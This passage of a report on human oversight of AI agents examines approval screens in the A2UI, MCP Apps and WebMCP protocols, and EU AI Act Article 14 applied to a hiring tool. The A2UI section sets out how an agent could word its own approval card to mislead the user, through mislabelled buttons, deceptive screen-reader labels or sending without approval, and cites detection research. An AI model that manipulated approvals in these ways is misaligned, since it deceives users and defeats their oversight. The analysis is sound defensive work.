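       "value": {"@path": "/draft/body"}},
      {"id": "send", "component": "Button", "child": "send_label",
       "action": {"event": {"name": "send_email",
                            "context": {"draftId": "d41"}}}},
      {"id": "send_label", "component": "Text", "text": "Send"},
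      {"id": "discard", "component": "Button", "child": "discard_label",
       "action": {"event": {"name": "discard_email",
                            "context": {"draftId": "d41"}}}},
      {"id": "discard_label", "component": "Text", "text": "Discard"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The message has two main parts, a data model and a list of components. The data model holds the recipient and the text of the email. The list is flat, each component has a name, and containers refer to their contents by name. An entry such as "@path" gives the location in the data model of the text the host should show.

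The host first checks that every component in the message is in the catalog, has the required properties and sits in a permitted place. If the agent had asked for a "PaymentForm" that the catalog doesn't contain, the host would reject the message and return an error, which the agent could use to correct its message.

The host then draws the card with its own buttons and fonts, starting from the component named "root". The consultant can edit the email in the text field. Her typing changes the host's copy of the data straight away, but the agent receives nothing until she presses a button. When she presses "Send", the host returns an event:

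```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "action": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "surfaceId": "email_card",
    "sourceComponentId": "send",
    "timestamp": "2026-12-04T09:12:00Z",
    "context": {"draftId": "d41"}
  }
}
```

This card contains a serious mistake that validation won't catch. The event identifies the draft by number but doesn't include the text. If the consultant changes "Monday at two" to "Monday at three", the agent doesn't receive the edit and sends the original. To fix this, the agent's developer could put the recipient and message in the event's context, using the same "@path" entries as the card. The event would then return the words on her screen when she clicked.

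Even then, A2UI reports her button press to the agent that proposed the email, but the protocol doesn't make the agent send the text she approved. If the agent has direct access to her mail account, it could also send the email without showing her the card.

### Who controls the wording and layout?

In this example, the agent wrote the request for its own approval. It could have left out the recipient, put the text of the email behind a tab or omitted the "Discard" button, and the A2UI message would still have been valid. A2UI lists approval dashboards among the things agents might generate, but the specification has no rule about what an approval screen must contain.

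Uddin and Hajira (2026) point out in *AegisUI* that a button marked "View invoice" could delete an account and still pass every check of the format of the message containing it. They trained software on 4,000 artificial messages to detect this and other attacks, and the best version caught 148 of 200 malicious messages in the test. Misleading labels were the hardest type of attack to detect.

A person who uses a screen reader depends even more on the agent. A2UI lets an agent give any component a separate label for assistive technology, and the host must announce that label in place of the visible one. This helps when a button shows only an icon. But an agent could also give a button marked "Send" the separate label "Continue", and a sighted colleague who checked the card would see nothing wrong.

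The agent can also attach to the event a sentence describing what the user did, such as "Approved the email to the client". If a company keeps these sentences as its record of approvals, an auditor will read the agent's description of the user's decision.

An approval card that looks native to the app could be a problem, though Google presents this native look as an advantage of an agent's screens. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* explains that much of a browser's security relies on people being able to tell the browser's own controls from a web page's content. If an agent's card looks exactly like the mail program's own, the consultant can't tell whether the wording came from the program or from the agent requesting her approval. The polish may also make her less careful, since people in the Stanford study found generated screens more professional than text.

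Neely (2026), in *When the agent draws the screen*, argues that before an agent generates its first form, a company should list the steps that must always appear. A2UI lets a host enforce such a list. For example, the host can add its own "EmailApproval" component to the catalog and let the agent supply only the draft's number. The component fetches the draft from the mail program, shows the recipient and full text in fixed wording, and always has both buttons. A2UI also lets a host specify where a component may appear. If "EmailApproval" can only be the top component on a screen, the agent can't surround it with text, though it can still write something persuasive in the chat above.

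The specification also lets the host require a real click for certain functions, such as opening a web page, so an agent can't trigger them by sending a message. A host could protect a "send this draft" function in the same way. But the agent could still attach that function to a button labelled "View draft", so the host would also have to control the label.

Under *SEP-1865*, the MCP Apps specification (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), the service that provides a tool also writes its page. If the consultant's mail provider supplies the card, the agent doesn't control its wording. The page appears when the agent uses a tool, so that tool should only prepare the draft. When she presses "Send", the page would call a second tool to send it.

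This protects her from a mistaken agent but not from a dishonest service. The host shows the page in a sealed-off frame, can inspect its template in advance and can log the messages it sends. According to the Model Context Protocol project (2025), hosts can also require the user's approval when a page tries to use a tool, but they don't have to. One host might send the email as soon as she clicks, while another asks her again in its own wording.

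WebMCP leaves the question most open. A mail site can mark its "send" function as consequential, which signals to the browser or the agent that it may need to ask the user first. The site can also ask the user itself, through the function "requestUserInteraction". But in the April 2026 draft, the steps for that function were still a "TODO", and the section on security and privacy was empty. Even a prompt from the browser may contain the site's wording, because the site supplies the title that the browser uses to identify each function.

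Because three parties can ask, the consultant could get several prompts for one email, or none. Members of the WebMCP group, hosted by the web standards organisation W3C, discussed double prompting and browser-managed consent in December 2025 (W3C, 2025). By May 2026, they had agreed to begin an outside review but still had no formal account of the threats (W3C, 2026). In September, Chrome's guidance still described consent as under discussion.

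The group also has to consider who is responsible when an agent misreads a function's description, a problem raised in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025). If a shop calls a function "complete basket", an agent might call it to see the total and buy the goods instead. The shop could blame the agent's interpretation, and the agent's developer could blame the shop's wording. A clear rule about who must ask the user for confirmation would prevent some of these disputes.

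| | Who words the approval | Who draws it | What the specification provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2UI | The agent, unless the host fixes the wording | The host | No rule on approvals, but hosts can restrict components and functions |
| MCP Apps | The service that provides the tool | The service, inside the host's frame | Hosts can require approval before the page uses a tool |
| WebMCP | The site, the browser or the agent, depending on who asks | Whoever asks | A way for sites to ask, unfinished in the April 2026 draft |

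### Who can enforce the rules, and who can test them?

| | Who can enforce it | How to test compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Design guidelines | The company that builds the product | Reviewers inspect the product and may disagree |
| Behaviour documents | The model's developer, through training | Run many test cases and count the failures |
| Protocols | The host, by rejecting invalid messages | Send valid and invalid messages and check the response |

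Guidelines are the easiest of the three to ignore. A company can refuse to release a product that breaks its own guidelines, but Microsoft can't make other companies follow its 18 guidelines. Compliance is also partly a matter of opinion, since reviewers might disagree about whether a line of small print makes clear how well a system works.

For a behaviour document, outsiders can test a model without the developer's cooperation, as *HumanAgencyBench* does when it scores models on whether they ask for missing information. But a test of this kind can only estimate how often a model breaks a rule. Suppose a model pauses before sending an email in all 300 test cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is

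(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 test cases in a row. A perfect score on 300 cases is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or ten unapproved emails in every thousand. To rule out failure rates above 0.1% with the same confidence, the model would have to pass about 3,000 cases in a row. These figures assume that the test cases resemble real use, which is harder to ensure for an agent that accepts any request.

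A host can enforce a protocol automatically. For example, it can reject every message that contains an unknown component, and anyone with a copy of the software can confirm that it does. But automatic enforcement only works for requirements that a program can check. A format check can confirm that a button has a label, but not that the consultant will understand it. A host also can't fail a test for omitting a safeguard that the specification makes optional.

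The mail program would be the safest place to enforce the strictest rule in the consultant's case, that no email leaves without her click. It could refuse to send anything from the agent unless she had approved that exact text on the host's own approval card. If the model failed to ask her, the email would then be delayed rather than sent without her approval. The model would still have to detect the two meetings on Friday, and designers would still have to write a card she can understand at a glance. None of the three protocols requires a mail program to work this way, so for now the company that makes the program decides.

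## Law: what governments require of interfaces

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that reschedules meetings isn't on the list, but one sold for choosing whom to hire would be. The Act therefore mostly lets the company that makes a mail program decide whether an agent can send email without a click from the user.

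Suppose a vendor sells employers software that sorts job applications. A supermarket chain uses it to sort 600 applications for ten jobs. The software scores each CV from 0 to 100 and puts the applicant under "invite", "maybe" or "reject". A recruiter checks the lists before the rejection emails go out. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

### Article 14 on a hiring screen

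Article 14(1) of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so the law covers the interface as well. If the system sent a rejection email as soon as it scored a CV, the recruiter could not step in before the candidate was rejected. The vendor could give the recruiter time by holding each rejection for two days.

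The second paragraph sets the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. In hiring, the main risk is discrimination, and an obvious misuse is to reject everyone who scores below 60 without opening their CVs. The screen could block a mass rejection until the recruiter has read a random sample of the CVs. It could also show whether the system invites some groups less often than others.

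Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now lets deployers as well as providers use such data to detect bias, where this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. It doesn't oblige the supermarket to look for bias.

Under the third paragraph, oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The vendor can build measures into the product or identify some for the employer to carry out. For example, the vendor can build the two-day hold, but only the supermarket can give the recruiter enough time. If she has two hours for 600 applications, she can spend an average of 12 seconds on each. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but neither article sets a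 minimum review time.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | What the hiring screen could provide |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and spot anomalies | A list of CVs it tends to misread, such as those with foreign qualifications; an alert if the rejection rate jumps from 60% to 90% |
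| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system automatically or too much | Some CVs with the score hidden until the recruiter has recorded her own view |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A plain explanation of what a score of 72 means |
| 4(d) | Choose not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A view without scores; one click to move an applicant; a way to reopen a rejection |
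| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A button that stops the scoring and holds every unsent rejection |

Clause 4(b) is the easiest to satisfy on paper. It requires awareness of automation bias, and a vendor might argue that a banner reading "AI can make mistakes" is enough, but the experiments on confidence labels give little reason to expect a banner to work. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has a non-binding guide to Article 14 that recommends a stronger measure, a "forced error mode" that tests whether people rely on the system too much. The vendor could add an invented applicant who is clearly qualified, put her under "reject" and see whether the recruiter notices.

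Clause 4(c) is difficult to meet because a recruiter could read a score of 72 as a 72% chance of doing the job well, or as a higher score than 72% of applicants got. AESIA suggests counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, the screen might show that an applicant would have moved to "invite" if she had a forklift licence. The vendor can check this by adding the licence to her CV and scoring it again, so it is more dependable than the model's own written account of its reasoning.

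Clause 4(d) covers disregarding, overriding and reversing a system's output. The recruiter disregards a score if she reads the CV without it, and overrides it if she invites someone the system rejected. To reverse a rejection, she must undo its effects, which may be impossible once the applicant has taken another job. The two-day hold protects her ability to reverse a decision better than an "undo" button that appears after the email has gone.

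The "stop" button in clause 4(e) makes most sense for a machine that is safe when stopped, which a hiring system may not be. If a recruiter stops the system with 400 CVs unscored, and on Friday the software automatically rejects everyone without a score, stopping it has harmed those 400 people. In a safe state, their applications would go into a queue for a person to read.

The last paragraph of Article 14 is much more specific, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm only 4%. The rate could return to nearly 20% if the second reviewer can see the first one's answer, so the interface should hide that answer. The requirement does not apply to policing,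 migration, border control or asylum where the second check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### What applies now and what has been postponed

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed it, along with the other main duties for high-risk systems. The European Union said the postponement was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

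| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California's law on companion chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 for listed uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

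Even in December 2027, some hiring screens won't have to comply. A product already on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore launch a poor screen in November 2027 and have a reason not to improve it. The exemption may not last long for products whose makers keep replacing the underlying model, but somebody will have to decide which updates count as significant.

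In the meantime, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already limits how far the supermarket can automate its rejections. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person, and its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Where an exception allows such a decision, the applicant can usually still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. Article 14 of the AI Act adds a list of what the recruiter's screen must let her do, which the GDPR doesn't include.

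Another postponed duty, in Article 26, requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs would then still be available to examine if an applicant complained three months after being rejected.

### A standard for testing oversight

An inspector who visits the supermarket in 2028 will need a way to decide whether the recruiter can oversee the hiring system "effectively". In *The European commitment to human-centered technology*, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues warned before the Act was final that many of its terms weren't defined in enough detail. They argue that what matters is how well users perceive, understand and predict how a system processes information, which a questionnaire about satisfaction with its explanations doesn't measure. A tester could show recruiters 20 new CVs and ask which ones the system would probably misjudge.

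The EU usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that complies with a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the system does not meet them. A design team may therefore pay more attention to the standard than to Article 14.

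The standard for human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its contents list divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It also lists sections on how quickly an overseer has to react, overload, and cases where nobody could intervene in time.

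One section of the draft covers testing for automation bias, which could let inspectors check compliance with the weakest clause of Article 14. How useful that section is will depend on whether vendors must reach a minimum score and test people under a normal workload. The BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as aimed mainly at organisations that supply AI systems and not specific to any sector. The draft is therefore unlikely to set a limit on how many qualified applicants a recruiter may wrongly reject.

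The European standards bodies wanted the AI standards to be available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts. The bodies also agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation went well. The end-of-2026 deadline still looks hard to meet, because comments on the oversight draft are open until October. The Commission also has to review each published standard before listing it. A related standard on quality management had passed its formal vote by June but had not been harmonised, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

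Until the oversight standard is ready, vendors have to design from the legal text, the draft and guides like the Spanish one. People outside the standards committees may also have trouble following decisions that affect them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed.

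### Telling people they are dealing with an AI system

Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the Omnibus did not postpone the duty to disclose chatbots. Under Article 50, an AI system that interacts directly with people must be designed so that they learn it is an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The information must be clear, accessible and given no later than the first interaction, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

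If the supermarket uses a chatbot to ask applicants which shifts they can work, the chatbot has to identify itself as an AI system at the start. This duty doesn't cover a system that sorts CVs in the background, because applicants don't interact with it. From December 2027, Article 26 will require employers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Until then, an applicant may not learn that an AI system has scored her CV.

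Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The marks must be machine-readable, so a person may not see them unless her software checks for them. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, requires specific interface elements. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer service bots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must show a clear notice that it is AI. For users the operator knows are minors, the chatbot must by default show a reminder, at least every three hours of continuing use, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

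The operator also needs a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An inspector can check the break reminder with a test account and a clock, which is far easier than checking whether a recruiter can oversee a hiring system. But a company can comply without helping anyone. A teenager may dismiss the reminder without reading it, or avoid it by giving a false age. Someone who uses the chatbot for an hour every evening may never see the reminder. In the four-week ChatGPT trial described earlier, adults used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, so the rule is aimed at unusually long sessions. To find out whether the reminder shortens those sessions,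 researchers would have to compare users who get it with similar users who don't.

Britain has proposed an international agreement on AI, but it is still a political aim and doesn't yet specify any interface requirements. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His government wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, among other things.

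### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like Article 14 can backfire. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies assign to them. He also found that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer to justify adopting an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

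A little arithmetic shows how much can depend on the reviewer. If a system wrongly rejects a share e of qualified applicants, and the recruiter catches a share H of those mistakes, the share who still lose their chance is

e · (1 − H)

Suppose the system wrongly rejects 10% of applicants. A vendor that assumes the recruiter catches 80% of these mistakes can advertise an error rate of 2%. If she catches only 15%, the rate is 8.5%. The supermarket might have refused to buy a system with that error rate, so the untested assumption about the recruiter helped to sell it.

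Under the Act, human oversight is meant for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, which include accuracy and data quality. The vendor therefore can't legally use the recruiter as an excuse for a badly built model. A company may still be tempted to spend less on the model if it can promise that a person will check the results.

Green's first claim is also too strong if it means that people can never provide effective oversight. In the experiments on approving an agent's actions, people stopped most of the harmful or unwanted actions in some cases and few in others. These results support his worry about assuming that oversight works, but they also suggest that some forms of oversight are worth having.

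One reply, which Green himself favours, is to test oversight before deployment. He would make agencies justify their use of an algorithm, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and get public approval before adopting it. For the hiring screen, the vendor could ask recruiters to review a normal day's applications with 20 known mistakes among them. Testing a single recruiter wouldn't be enough, because if she caught 12 of the 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

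Another reply, from Sterz and colleagues, is to specify the conditions for effective oversight. An inspector could check many of these without an experiment, such as whether the recruiter is allowed to overrule a score and whether her pay depends on how fast she works. But a recruiter could meet every condition an inspector can check and still miss most mistakes. Testing shows whether oversight works, and when it doesn't, the conditions help identify what to fix.

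Human oversight is hard to turn into law. Gaube and colleagues point out that compliance criteria are hard to define and that standard evaluation methods may not capture the whole arrangement of people, software and organisation. A test result can also go out of date, because overseers may lose skills they no longer practise. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes that rules require overseers to show they can override the system and to practise regularly without it. Under such rules, a recruiter who passed the test in January might have to sort 50 CVs by hand each month and retake the test in July.

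The Omnibus has slightly loosened the requirement for general training. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains, and regulators could strengthen it by linking it to test results. If recruiters caught only 15% of the planted mistakes, the vendor would have to use that catch rate when calculating the product's error rate. If the error rate was too high, the vendor would have to improve the model, redesign the screen or withdraw the product.
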